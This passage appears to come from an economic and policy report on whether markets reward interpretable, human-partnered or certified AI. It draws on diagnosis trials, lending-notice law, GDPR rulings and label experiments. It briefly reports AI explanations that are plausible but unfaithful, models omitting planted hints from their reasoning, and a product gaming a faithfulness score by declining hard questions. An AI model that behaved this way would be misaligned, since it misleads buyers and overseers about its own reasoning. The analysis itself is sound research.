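The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, a summary of research published in 2025, reports a more hopeful result. Across over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 written cases, mixed groups of doctors and AI models were more accurate than groups of either alone. Doctors and AI models made different mistakes, which partly cancelled out. The researchers combined diagnoses that doctors and models had made separately, so no doctor could defer to an AI or reject its correct answer. A developer could copy this by recording the doctor's diagnosis before showing the AI's and combining the two by a fixed rule. Paying several doctors for each case would be hard to justify except when the diagnosis is both difficult and important.

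### Two medical studies with a missing comparison

The best recent evidence for human-partnered AI in practice comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of about 106,000 women. In one group, two radiologists read each scan without AI. In the other, an AI rated each scan's risk, and two radiologists read the riskiest scans while one read the rest.

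Radiologists with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for those without it, and raised no more false alarms. Women in the AI group had 12% fewer cancers diagnosed between screenings, although that difference could be due to chance. Interim results had also shown that AI support cut reading work by 44%. A health service that placed no value on human involvement itself would still want this product, because it finds more cancers with less labour.

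Microsoft's diagnostic study, published in October 2026, seems to support the opposite conclusion. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, asked for information and ordered tests in simulated cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that it was 83% accurate on 304 very hard cases. Doctors scored 36% with reference works and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and doctors 47%.

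These were general doctors working alone. Such hard cases would normally go to specialists or teams of doctors (Сизов, 2026, *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*). The simulation also did not measure patient outcomes.

Neither study shows whether doctors working with AI do better than AI alone. The Swedish trial had no group in which the AI read the scans by itself, and Microsoft didn't test doctors working with its system. Microsoft's planned hospital study may not show this either, because the researchers intend to compare the AI's assessments with ones that doctors make independently. Someone deciding whether to sell or buy a version that keeps the doctor involved needs results for doctors alone, AI alone and the two together on the same cases.

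### How a gain turns into a loss

Suppose an expert who is right 75% of the time by herself reviews an AI's answers. She corrects 40% of its wrong answers and overturns 5% of its right ones. For 1,000 cases, the results would be:

| AI alone | Mistakes she corrects | Right answers she spoils | Team | Team gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 120 | 35 | 78.5% | +3.5 points |
| 80% | 80 | 40 | 84.0% | +4.0 points |
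| 90% | 40 | 45 | 89.5% | −0.5 points |
| 96% | 16 | 48 | 92.8% | −3.2 points |
| 98% | 8 | 49 | 93.9% | −4.1 points |

She is equally skilled in every row. As the AI improves, she has fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to spoil. If *a* is the AI's accuracy, *c* the share of its mistakes she corrects and *s* the share of right answers she spoils, her review improves on the AI only while

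*a ÷ (1 − a) < c ÷ s*

Here *c* ÷ *s* is 8, so the review helps until the AI is right eight times as often as it is wrong, which is an accuracy of 89%. On Microsoft's hard cases, the AI was right about 4.9 times as often as it was wrong. To avoid lowering accuracy, a doctor reviewing it would have to correct its mistakes at almost five times the rate at which she overturned its right answers. That would be hard for someone who would solve about a third of those cases alone.

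The example probably overstates the expert's contribution, because a better AI's remaining mistakes may be harder to spot. The buyer also has to pay for her reviews. At €5 each, 1,000 reviews cost €5,000. With the 80% AI, they yield 40 more right answers, at €125 each. The buyer may therefore stop paying for reviews well before the team gain reaches zero.

But the table counts all mistakes equally. If the expert catches cancers the AI misses, and the mistakes she introduces are needless follow-up scans, her review is worth having even with the 98% AI, as long as a missed cancer is more than about six times as harmful as a needless scan.

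A person's contribution is more likely to last if it doesn't depend on her being better than the AI at the same task. She might step in only when she knows something the AI doesn't, such as what a patient told her in the corridor. If she still corrected 40% of the AI's mistakes but spoiled just 0.5% of its right answers, her review would improve accuracy until the AI alone was 98.8% accurate. She will have less information that the AI lacks as customers connect it to more of their records.

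The need for people to choose aims will probably last longer. A patient may prefer two good years at home to four years of hospital treatment, and a doctor can't learn that preference from a better diagnosis. Claude Code users mostly kept this kind of decision for themselves. A doctor can also take legal responsibility for a decision, however accurate the AI becomes. Taking responsibility doesn't improve the diagnosis, so a hospital will pay for it only if the law, an insurer or its patients require it.

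## What businesses and regulated industries buy

Laws require some businesses to explain automated decisions or to keep a person involved in them. An American bank has to give reasons when it refuses someone a loan, so it can't use a system if it has no way to identify the reasons for a refusal. Duties like this are the clearest source of demand for explanations, but a lender can usually comply by listing a few factors, which doesn't require an interpretable system. Where no such duty applies, there is little evidence that businesses choose AI suppliers for interpretability or human-partnered design.

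### How an organisation's purchase differs

Unlike a person choosing a chatbot for herself, a bank has to answer to customers, auditors and regulators for mistakes made by software it bought. The head of lending may want a product because it predicts defaults well, but a compliance officer who will never use it can veto the purchase if she couldn't defend its loan refusals.

The supplier then can't sell to that bank without providing explanations, but it may earn nothing extra for making them much better than the compliance officer needs.

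An organisation can also check things that a consumer can't. Suppose a lender refuses 20,000 applicants a year, and its software names the wrong main reason in 2% of cases. Each applicant sees one notice and can't test it. The lender sends 400 wrong notices, and if it reran 300 refusals with the stated problem fixed in each application, it would expect to find about six. It can write this test into the contract, along with a right to see records of the system's data, known faults and changes. Faithfulness is therefore less of a credence good for a large buyer that wants to know. Buyers may not always want to know, since Chan's loan officers avoided explanations when their bonuses depended on repayment.

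### Worries about AI, and reasons for choosing a supplier

Official surveys provide more information about why firms avoid AI than about how they choose it. In Eurostat's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026), the share of EU firms with at least ten employees that used AI rose from 8.1% in 2023 to 20% in 2025. Estimates from other surveys vary widely depending on how researchers define adoption and ask about it, according to Ipsos' *Making AI work for Europe* (2026), a review of about 70 studies.

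Eurostat also asked firms that had considered AI but weren't using it what had stopped them. The Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry's *Why companies that considered AI decided against it* reports that 70.31% cited a lack of expertise, 53.61% unclear legal consequences and 52.72% worries about data protection. Only 17.79% thought AI wouldn't be useful. The firms asked this question made up 11.1% of the total, according to the same source, so about 6% of all EU firms cited unclear legal consequences.

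None of these answers directly concerns explanations, nor do the other obstacles Euronews (2026) lists, such as incompatible equipment and missing data. Some firms may find the law unclear because they can't tell how an AI reaches its decisions. But legal advice might help a firm more than an interpretable product would if the firm doesn't know whether it may feed customer records into the system.

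When surveys mention explainability, many managers say it worries them, but far fewer say they are acting on it. In a 2024 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 40% of respondents called explainability a key risk of generative AI, but only 17% said they were working to reduce it. Regulated firms also buy systems they don't fully understand. In a survey of British financial firms published in 2024 by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 46% reported only a partial understanding of the AI they used, and 34% a complete one. Models bought from outside suppliers were a large part of the reason.

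None of these surveys asked firms which suppliers they had turned down, or why. A firm can worry about explainability and still buy the cheapest product that works.

### Reasons for a refused loan

In American lending, the path from a legal duty to a purchase is fairly direct:

1. A lender refuses an application. Regulation B, the rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, obliges it to send a written notice. As America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* sets out, the notice must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant that she has 60 days to request them.
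2. The reasons have to include the principal ones. Under the text quoted on BankersOnline, a forum for bank staff, the lender can't just cite its internal standards or say that the applicant's credit score was too low.
3. The lender therefore needs to know, for every refusal, which factors counted most against the applicant.
4. A supplier whose system can't identify those factors has to add a tool that does, or lose the sale.

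A lender can comply by reading the factors off an additive model or by using separate software to estimate them for an opaque one. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which issues the regulation, says in its official interpretation that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. This amounts to a duty of faithfulness, but its effect depends on the lender and its examiners.

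Even a fully interpretable model doesn't settle which reasons to give. The interpretation allows several methods. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just qualified, or with the average for all applicants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the notice names the two factors on which she falls furthest short:

| Factor | Her points | Average, just qualified | Average, all applicants | Shortfall against just qualified | Shortfall against all |
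|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 20 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Years in job | 10 | 25 | 15 | 15 | 5 |
| Debts | 25 | 30 | 45 | 5 | 20 |

The lender tells her about her missed payments and her short time in the job if it uses the first method, and about her debts and her missed payments if it uses the second. Both notices are accurate and come from the same scorecard, but the first is more useful to someone who wants to qualify next time.

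The notice can also be very brief. The appendix to the regulation (August 2026 copy on CustomsMobile) lets a lender write "length of residence" without saying that the period was too short. A supplier can meet that standard with a ranked list of factors and has little commercial reason to offer more.

### Changes in the American rules

Lenders' duty to give applicants reasons has survived a period of deregulation, although the CFPB has withdrawn some of its guidance on it. In a 2022 circular, the agency told lenders that they still owed applicants specific reasons when they used complex algorithms, according to the law firm Krieg DeVault. The agency withdrew that circular on 12 May 2025, along with a later one on the use of its sample forms (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). Mitchell Sandler, another law firm, said in its *Monthly Fintech 5 Newsletter* (2025) that the 2022 circular had contained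 nothing new. That seems right, because the regulation makes no exception for complicated models.

A larger change took effect on 21 July 2026. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the new rule removes the "effects test", under which a neutral-looking lending policy could be unlawful if it harmed a protected group more than others. It also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and restricts special credit programmes. Cooley doesn't list the duty to give reasons among the changes. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, from the consumer law centre NCLC, describes the rule as gutting the CFPB's enforcement of fair lending.

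With the test removed, Regulation B gives lenders less reason to pay for understanding the whole model, although other laws still prohibit discrimination. A lender has to study how a model treats thousands of applicants to find out whether it is using postcodes as a stand-in for race, but needs only the main factors for one applicant to fill in a notice.

Bank supervisors are still interested in how lenders use AI. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is giving its examiners a framework for reviewing AI. The campaign group Better Markets objects that this framework leaves out the risks of algorithms refusing credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog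 says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026).

Colorado is adding its own duties for banks. From 1 January 2027, they will have to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show a refused customer all the data the AI used, and give her a way to correct mistakes (Crosman, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, 2026). The state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026).

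A list of the data an AI used doesn't explain how the AI used it. But a lender can list ten inputs much more easily than two thousand, so a legal duty to list them may reward simple models more than a duty to name the main reasons does.

### Automated decisions in Europe

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. A firm may make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the firm relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person have a human intervene, express their view and contest the decision. Under Article 15, the person can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

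The EU's Court of Justice has brought these duties closer to the companies that build the systems. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that a credit score can itself be the automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A company that sells scores can then owe the safeguards directly to people who never chose it as a supplier.

In 2025 the court ruled on a case in which a phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how her data had affected the result. A mathematical formula wouldn't be enough, but an explanation of how different data would have changed the outcome could be. Dun & Bradstreet couldn't refuse outright to explain the result by claiming a trade secret. It had to show the disputed information to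 a regulator or court, which would decide how much the customer could see.

This gives developers a stronger reason to build interpretable systems than the American notice does. A developer can test a counterfactual explanation by running the model again. A list of factors doesn't show how much each one mattered. The ruling also makes it harder to charge for a secret formula, which Rudin described as a commercial advantage of opacity. Fines for violating people's rights under the GDPR can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

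A firm can stay outside Article 22 of the GDPR by having a person make the decision, which creates a market for human-partnered tools. It also gives firms a reason to employ someone just to click "approve". European data protection authorities consider a token reviewer insufficient, so a careful buyer would want records of how often reviewers overrule the system and whether they are right to do so. Other buyers would skip these records to save money, at the risk of being asked for them later.

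### Why simple models are still common

Interpretable models are already widely used in important decisions about people. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw on their earlier list of about 50 uses of machine learning to predict individuals' behavior, such as whether they will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most use decades-old statistical methods, usually regression with a few hand-picked inputs. Random forests are rare, and they found no use of transformers, the kind of network behind chatbots.

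Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this mainly to safety, often enforced through regulation such as the EU AI Act, and add that organisations change slowly. They also ask for more research on the causes, which matter to developers. A better interpretable model should sell if regulation or caution keeps buyers on simple models, but buyers who stay with them out of inertia may not want a new model of any kind.

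Regulation may partly explain why banks use simpler models in lending than in fraud detection. They must give written reasons when they refuse a loan, but not when they block a payment. They have used neural networks to catch card fraud since the early 1990s, so they have the skills to use complex models and don't reject them on principle. However, fraud also suits complex models better, because a bank soon learns whether a payment was fraudulent, while a loan can take years to go bad. The duty to give reasons makes complex models more expensive but doesn't rule them out. The American online lender Upstart has the same duty as any other lender, and it advertises models with well over 1,000 variables.

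It can't explain the use of simple models in child protection, which doesn't involve credit applications, but caution might. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool from the health software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what doctors already suspected.

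The example supports caution about systems a buyer can't inspect, but it is weaker evidence against complex methods. In their 2021 evaluation, Wong and colleagues described the Epic tool as a form of regression. Hospitals bought it even though its proprietary formula made the faulty input hard to find, however simple the arithmetic.

Inertia probably contributes too. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that factories took decades to benefit from electricity because owners first had to reorganise them around it. A simpler explanation, which may matter as much as any of these, is that agencies have little to gain from replacing an old regression if Rudin is right that a few variables often predict as well as a complex model.

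Interpretable models can be widely used and still bring developers little revenue, because a hospital's own analyst, for example, can fit a regression with free software.

### Revenue, cheap models and start-ups

Anthropic's growth is weak evidence that safety sells. The company presents itself as unusually careful and funds a large interpretability team, and its revenue rose to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a securities filing that *Fortune* reported in November. But it also had some of the best models available, especially for programming, and customers may have bought those while caring little about how the company studies them. In the same quarter, Anthropic stopped asking Claude Code users, by default, to approve each action, and its growth slowed. The timing doesn't show that this change slowed growth, and the effect of the company's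 reputation for safety is no easier to separate from everything else that changed during the year.

The rapid adoption of Chinese open-weight models is evidence of what buyers care about when price matters. A November 2026 report by the Republican chairs of two US House committees, covered by *The Record*, found that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, use these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good. The chairs regard this as a security risk, so they had no reason to exaggerate the models' appeal.

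Open weights also let a buyer read full reasoning traces and study the network directly, but this is probably not a major attraction, since it did not feature among the reasons. Customisation gives a company control over its tools, but it doesn't necessarily give the employees who use them a real part in the work.

Investors are more enthusiastic. Goodfire, the interpretability start-up, raised $50 million from investors including Anthropic (*Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*), and another $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* names Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute (a biology research organisation) as partners and mentions customers, but gives no revenue. Its results include a language model that makes things up half as often and a new class of signs for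 detecting Alzheimer's disease. A customer could want either without valuing interpretability for its own sake.

Goodfire's most eager potential buyer seems to have been another AI developer, OpenAI. It considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion, at least four times Goodfire's February valuation, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke to Goodfire several times during the summer of 2026, while his staff were trying to understand how their AI had caused security breaches. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that would evaluate OpenAI's models and safeguards from within the company.

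The start-ups that promote collaboration offer even less evidence of sales. Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised $2 billion in July 2025 at a valuation of $12 billion, and said it wanted to build AI that works with people. Its first product, Tinker, helps developers customise open-weight models. Humans&, founded to build AI around human relationships, was a few months old when it raised $480 million in January 2026 at a valuation of about $4.5 billion. These sums reflect investors' expectations or their opinion of the founders, and no customer had yet had to choose between a collaborative product and an ordinary one.

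### Records that would isolate the effect of design

Tender records could show whether explanations win contracts. Suppose a public hospital awards up to 10 of 100 points for explanations. The winner scores 82, including 8 for explanations, and the runner-up scores 79, including 3. Without those points the runner-up would have won by 76 to 74, so explanations decided the contract. A researcher could repeat this calculation over several hundred tenders and count how often the winner changes. The count would be approximate, since bidders would have bid differently if explanations had carried no points. It also wouldn't show whether buyers rewarded faithful explanations unless they had tested for faithfulness.

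The renewal test suggested earlier for agents that check their plans would also work for a more interpretable version of a product already on sale, provided the developer assigned customers to the two versions at random and kept the underlying model and the price the same. If 87% of customers with the new version renewed after a year and 83% of the others did, the design would have raised retention by four percentage points. The developer would need about 1,250 customers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference that size. A company that sells chatbots to small businesses has that many, but one that sells to 40 hospitals doesn't, and would learn more by asking the hospitals that turned it down what they bought instead.

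Colorado's law creates a natural experiment, so no developer has to organise a test. Researchers could compare the models lenders use there before and after January 2027 with those used in neighbouring states. Large banks may use one model for the whole country, which would hide some of the law's effect, so the comparison would work best with lenders that operate in a single state.

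## Why good design can go unrewarded, and what labels change

A buyer who can't tell a faithful explanation from a convincing but unfaithful one has no reason to pay more for the faithful one. Developers who spend money on faithfulness can then lose sales to those who don't, even if every buyer wants it. An accurate certificate could solve this. In most experiments so far, certification labels made people more willing to use AI, but the products were nearly always imaginary, so the labels rarely reflected any real quality.

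### How bad systems drive out good ones

The economist George Akerlof described the problem in a 1970 paper on the market for "lemons", American slang for bad used cars. Suppose two kinds of AI assistant are on sale. They look alike, but the good kind gives faithful explanations and the bad kind makes up plausible ones. The numbers are invented:

| | Worth to a buyer | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|
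| Good system | 100 | 70 |
| Bad system | 20 | 10 |

If buyers could tell good systems from bad ones, they would pay up to 100 for a good one, and its developer would make a profit of up to 30. But buyers know only that half the systems are good. The average system is worth 60 to them, so they offer no more than 60. Developers of good systems would lose 10 on every sale at that price, so they leave the market. Buyers realise that only bad systems remain, and the price falls to 20. Nobody sells good systems, even though buyers would pay more for one than it costs to make.

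In this example, the market would survive if good systems made up at least 62.5% of the total, because the average value would then be at least 70.

The owner of a bad used car finds out when it breaks down, and can then claim on the warranty or warn others about the dealer. But an AI's explanation is a credence good, which means its buyer may never find out whether it is faithful. Free trials, customer reviews and money-back guarantees therefore do little to help a developer whose explanations are faithful.

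Even the quality of predictions can be hard to judge. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 experiment by Biermann, Horton and Walter in which people struggled to judge an algorithm's predictions both before and after using them. Explanations could make predictions harder to judge.

A large lender can partly avoid the problem by testing the software on its own loan refusals. Consumers and small firms can't run such tests, so they have the most to gain from having someone else check the software.

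### What a certificate adds

Suppose an independent body starts testing these assistants and charges developers a fee of 10. If the test is always accurate, certified systems sell for 100. The developer of a good system spends 70 on the system and 10 on the fee, and makes a profit of 20. A bad system can't pass, so it sells for 20 and its developer makes a profit of 10. Good systems return to the market, and developers have a reason to build them.

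Now suppose the test passes some bad systems by mistake. A bad system sells for 20 without a certificate and 100 with one, so a pass is worth 80 to its developer. If *f* is the share of bad systems that pass, applying is worthwhile when

*80f > 10*, that is, when *f > 12.5%*

Below 12.5%, the fee and the risk of failing deter developers of bad systems from applying, so every certified system is good even though the test is imperfect. This is encouraging for anyone designing a certificate. A higher fee would deter more bad applicants, but it would also reduce the profit on good systems, and a fee of 30 would eliminate it.

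A test can also do harm by failing good systems. A developer whose good system fails has to sell it for 20, which is 80 less than if it had passed. The expected profit was only 20, so if the test failed more than one good system in four, their developers would leave again.

The 12.5% figure assumes that certified systems keep selling for 100. If buyers could discover faults through use, they would learn that some certified systems were bad and offer less. For example, if every developer of a bad system applied and 20% of those systems passed, one certified system in six would be bad. A certified system would be worth about 87 on average, and the developer of a good one would still make about 7. If more than a third of bad systems passed, the certified price would fall below 80 and developers would stop making good systems.

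With a credence good, buyers may not notice, and the price could stay near 100. The certificate could then keep good systems on the market and still give developers a reason to build bad ones. A developer who applies with a bad system makes 80*f* on average, after paying for the system and the fee. Once *f* is above 25%, that is more than the 20 a developer makes from a good system.

### Why developers don't disclose everything

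In theory, developers of good systems could solve the problem by publishing evidence of their quality. Economists call this unravelling. Suppose three systems are worth 100, 60 and 20, and buyers offer the average, 60, for any system whose developer says nothing. The developer of the best system publishes its quality and charges 100. Buyers then offer only 40, the average of the other two, so the developer of the middle system publishes too. Buyers can then infer that the remaining system is the worst one.

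The argument works only if buyers can check what developers publish, publishing is cheap, and buyers treat silence as a bad sign. According to Erlei and colleagues, unravelling is often incomplete because sellers publicise favourable results, delay or bury unfavourable ones, and make information too complicated for buyers to use. For instance, when nutrition labels were voluntary, makers of healthier foods used them but makers of less healthy foods often didn't, and mandatory labels changed what people bought.

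An AI developer can easily report results selectively without lying. Language models mention some kinds of planted hint in their reasoning more often than others, so a developer could publish results only for the kinds its model mentions most often. Presenting the results in technical language would help discourage questions.

Compulsory disclosure can also have side effects. Public report cards for health-care providers influenced patients' choices, but Erlei and colleagues note that the report cards also led providers to select patients by risk. Similarly, an AI developer could make its product decline the questions it explains badly, which would raise the product's faithfulness score without making any explanation more faithful.

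### Choosing among good and bad AI systems

Erlei and colleagues built a small version of this market to see how buyers behave. They gave 330 people 30 decisions each: ten on whether a skin image showed signs of cancer, ten on whether to approve a loan, and ten on whether a hotel review was fake. Participants could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. They earned 30 coins, worth about ten cents, for every right answer.

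Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. The researchers replaced all ten systems after every decision, so nobody could find a good one and keep using it. Depending on the group, 30%, 60% or 90% of the systems were bad.

Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy score which, like an imperfect certificate, was high for every good system but also for a third of the bad ones. A final group of 30 people, for whom 90% of the systems were bad, saw both the score and a rating of each system's training data, and could use the two together to identify a good system with certainty.

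The first three columns of this table follow from the design of the experiment, and the last gives the result of showing accuracy scores alone:

| Bad systems | Good systems among those with a high score | Chance that a high-scoring system is right | Extra coins per ten decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in 10 | 7 of 8 | 81% | 36.4 |
| 6 in 10 | 4 of 6 | 65% | 23.8 |
| 9 in 10 | 1 of 4 | 34% | 8.0 (could be chance) |

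A gain of 36.4 coins equals about 1.2 more right answers in every ten. The same score was worth much less when most systems were bad, because most of the high-scoring systems were bad too. The researchers expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own, so when nine in ten systems were bad, participants who saw only accuracy scores would have done better to ignore the AI.

People who saw the scores did better because they picked better systems, not because they delegated more often. Erlei and colleagues say this was enough to offset a doubling in the share of bad systems, which seems a little overstated. They estimate that the doubling, from 30% to 60%, cost people who saw no scores about 39 coins per ten decisions, and that showing the scores recovered about 25.

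People who saw no scores learned little from experience, even though they found out after every decision whether the answer was right. They delegated too little when bad systems were rare and too much when bad systems were common. Buyers of explanations rarely get that much feedback, so they would probably learn less.

The group with full information earned about 91 coins more per ten decisions than people who saw only names. But even they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions, when they could have given every one to a system that was right 90% of the time. This cost them an average of 147 coins over the 30 decisions. Their total earnings imply that they were right on only about half the decisions they kept, no better than chance.

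Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish for control and lingering distrust as possible reasons, but the experiment can't separate them. Seeing nine bad systems for every good one may also have discouraged people. The group had only 30 people, so the exact share is uncertain, but the gap between 58% and 100% is too large to dismiss. A developer of a good system can therefore lose customers even after proving its quality. Some of those customers might accept a version that let them adjust its answers, as people did with the forecasting model in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiment.

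The experiment tested only the buyers' side of the market, with no real sellers or changing prices, so it can't show whether good developers would leave or come back. The bad systems were also far worse than guessing, while the differences between real products may be small and much harder to notice.

### What certification labels do to trust

Most consumers will never read an accuracy report, so researchers have tested whether a simple label is enough. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues interviewed 12 people and then surveyed 302 others in Switzerland for *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023). They used an existing label from the Swiss Digital Initiative, a non-profit foundation. The label covers security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users.

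Each respondent chose one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loans) and one low-stakes use (music, route planning or price comparison). They rated each from 0 to 100, read about the label, and then rated the same uses again on the assumption that the AI had earned it:

| | Average without the label | Rise with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 9.1 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 8.4 |
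| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 6.6 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 4.6 |

These are small to medium effects, between 0.27 and 0.51 standard deviations. The true effects may be smaller, because the same people answered both times and no comparison group answered twice without hearing about the label. Some respondents probably guessed what the researchers hoped to find. The foundation that owns the label paid 2,500 Swiss francs towards the survey but had no part in the analysis.

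The interviews were less favorable to the label. Interviewees pointed out that it didn't cover how accurate an AI was, and some worried that it could encourage "blind trust". Only two of the 12 said the "fair user interaction" criterion covered what they had expected from its name. In the survey, 81% preferred an AI with the label, but only 55% agreed the label addressed their concerns about AI.

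de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, ran a more careful test by comparing people who saw a label with others who didn't. In all three of their studies, some or all participants imagined applying for a job through MyJob, an invented AI that decides whom to interview. In the third study, half the participants instead considered an AI that recommends music. The researchers measured trust in the system's competence and intention to use it on seven-point scales:

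| Study | Participants | Label | Rise in trust in competence | Rise in intention to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | Plain seal | 0.95 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 232 | Plain seal | 2.06 | 2.21 |
| 2 | (same study) | Seal listing seven principles | 2.63 | 2.46 |
| 3 | 846 | Seal listing seven principles | 0.79 | 0.64 |

The third study deserves the most weight because its participants roughly matched the British population by age, gender and ethnicity. The other two studies used people recruited through social media and direct messages. The effects in the third study were much smaller, at about 0.66 standard deviations for trust and 0.43 for intention, but still substantial for a small picture and a paragraph of explanation.

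The label worked about equally well for job applications and music. Scharowski and colleagues found larger effects for high-stakes uses, but their respondents already rated the low-stakes uses highly, which left less room for those ratings to rise.

Participants in the third study then rated another AI system after being told it had no certificate. Those who had just seen a labelled system rated the unlabelled one 0.30 points lower on trust in its competence and 0.29 points lower on intention to use it than people who had seen no label. The label had raised intention to use the certified system by 0.64 points, so nearly a third of the certified developer's total advantage of 0.93 points came from people being less willing to use the uncertified system.

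In the worked example, when buyers think less of uncertified systems, the gap between certified and uncertified prices widens, which gives developers more reason to pay for a certificate. But it also hurts a small developer who has built a good system and can't afford the fee. The effect may be weaker in a shop, where nobody points out that a product has no certificate.

*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally made no difference to people's trust in an AI system, although trust did rise if people trusted the institution that issued the seal. Differences in trust in the issuer may explain some of the disagreement between studies. In their third study, de Almeida and colleagues described a nearly ideal issuer, telling people that a specialist foundation had awarded the label after a panel of experts checked the system.

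All these studies measured what people said about a product, mostly an imaginary one. Nobody in the experiments by Scharowski or de Almeida paid for an AI or gave one their data. Intentions can be a poor guide to purchases. For example, the chatbot users who worried about privacy had never paid for more of it.

An online study came closer to real use by having 644 people work with an AI that identified bacterial infestation. According to OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, a summary of the research, certification raised trust and reduced vigilance before people used the system, but these effects faded once they had used it. This is more reassuring for accuracy than for faithfulness, because people can learn how accurate a product is by using it, but use may not correct a mistaken first impression of its faithfulness.

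### One seal or several grades

A single seal shows which products have passed, but it can't show which are bad, because a product without one may have failed or nobody may have applied. Scharowski and colleagues make this point about voluntary labels. A seal also rewards only the improvement that takes a product past the pass mark. If a product has to mention 80% of planted hints to pass, a developer at 81% gains nothing from the label by reaching 95%, and one at 40% may decide that a pass is out of reach.

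A graded label can reward each of these steps. Pfeuffer (2025), in *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, showed 102 people imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants with low, intermediate or high grades for data security and privacy. Higher grades increased both trust and the extra amount people said they would pay. Labels in words produced more trust than traffic-light labels but a smaller price premium, so a regulator and a developer might prefer different designs.

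*The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026), a follow-up with 100 people, used the traffic-light label to grade overall trustworthiness. Trust, intention to use and the price premium people said they would pay all rose with the grade. Advertising slogans made no difference to trust, with or without a label. People who considered themselves more knowledgeable about AI responded more strongly to the grades.

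In both studies, people trusted products without a label about as much as products with the intermediate grade. This undermines the unravelling argument, which depends on buyers treating a missing label as a bad sign. If a graded label is voluntary, developers with a red light do better to hide it, and those with a yellow light have to pay for the test but gain nothing by showing the result. Only developers with a green light have a reason to take part, so the graded label works like a single seal.

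The drop in trust that de Almeida and colleagues found for unlabelled systems could eventually change this. If labels became common and people began to think less of products without one, developers would have a reason to show a yellow light. However, a drop of 0.3 points on a seven-point scale is probably too small to persuade many of them. A compulsory label would be more reliable, since developers would have to show a red light too.

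Grades also need careful design. The Lamarr Institute's *AI Labels* describes a prototype label modelled on the EU's energy label, with ratings for qualities such as accuracy, robustness and energy efficiency. In 16 interviews, people found it clear and useful for comparing models, but some misunderstood the term "robustness" or misread the overall score. Half doubted that the label's issuer would be objective.

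An overall score is a particular problem for interpretability because strong results elsewhere can hide a weak result there. Suppose a product scores 95 for privacy, 95 for security and 20 for the faithfulness of its explanations. Its average is a respectable-looking 70, and the developer could raise it further without changing the explanations. A label meant to reward faithful explanations would need a separate grade for them, or a rule that no product can get a good overall grade if it does badly on them.

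### When a label raises trust in everything

Labels can evidently make certified products more attractive than uncertified ones, and developers need that advantage to recover the cost of good design. But the certificate in the worked example brought good systems back only because bad ones couldn't easily get it.

Suppose the certifier sold its label to anyone for 10 without testing anything. If buyers believed the label, they would pay 100 for any certified system. The developer of a good system would make 20, as before, while the developer of a bad one would make 80, eight times its profit without the label. Half the buyers would pay 100 for something worth 20. If buyers found out that the certifier tested nothing, the certified price would fall to 60, and developers of good systems, who now spend 80 including the fee, would leave the market again.

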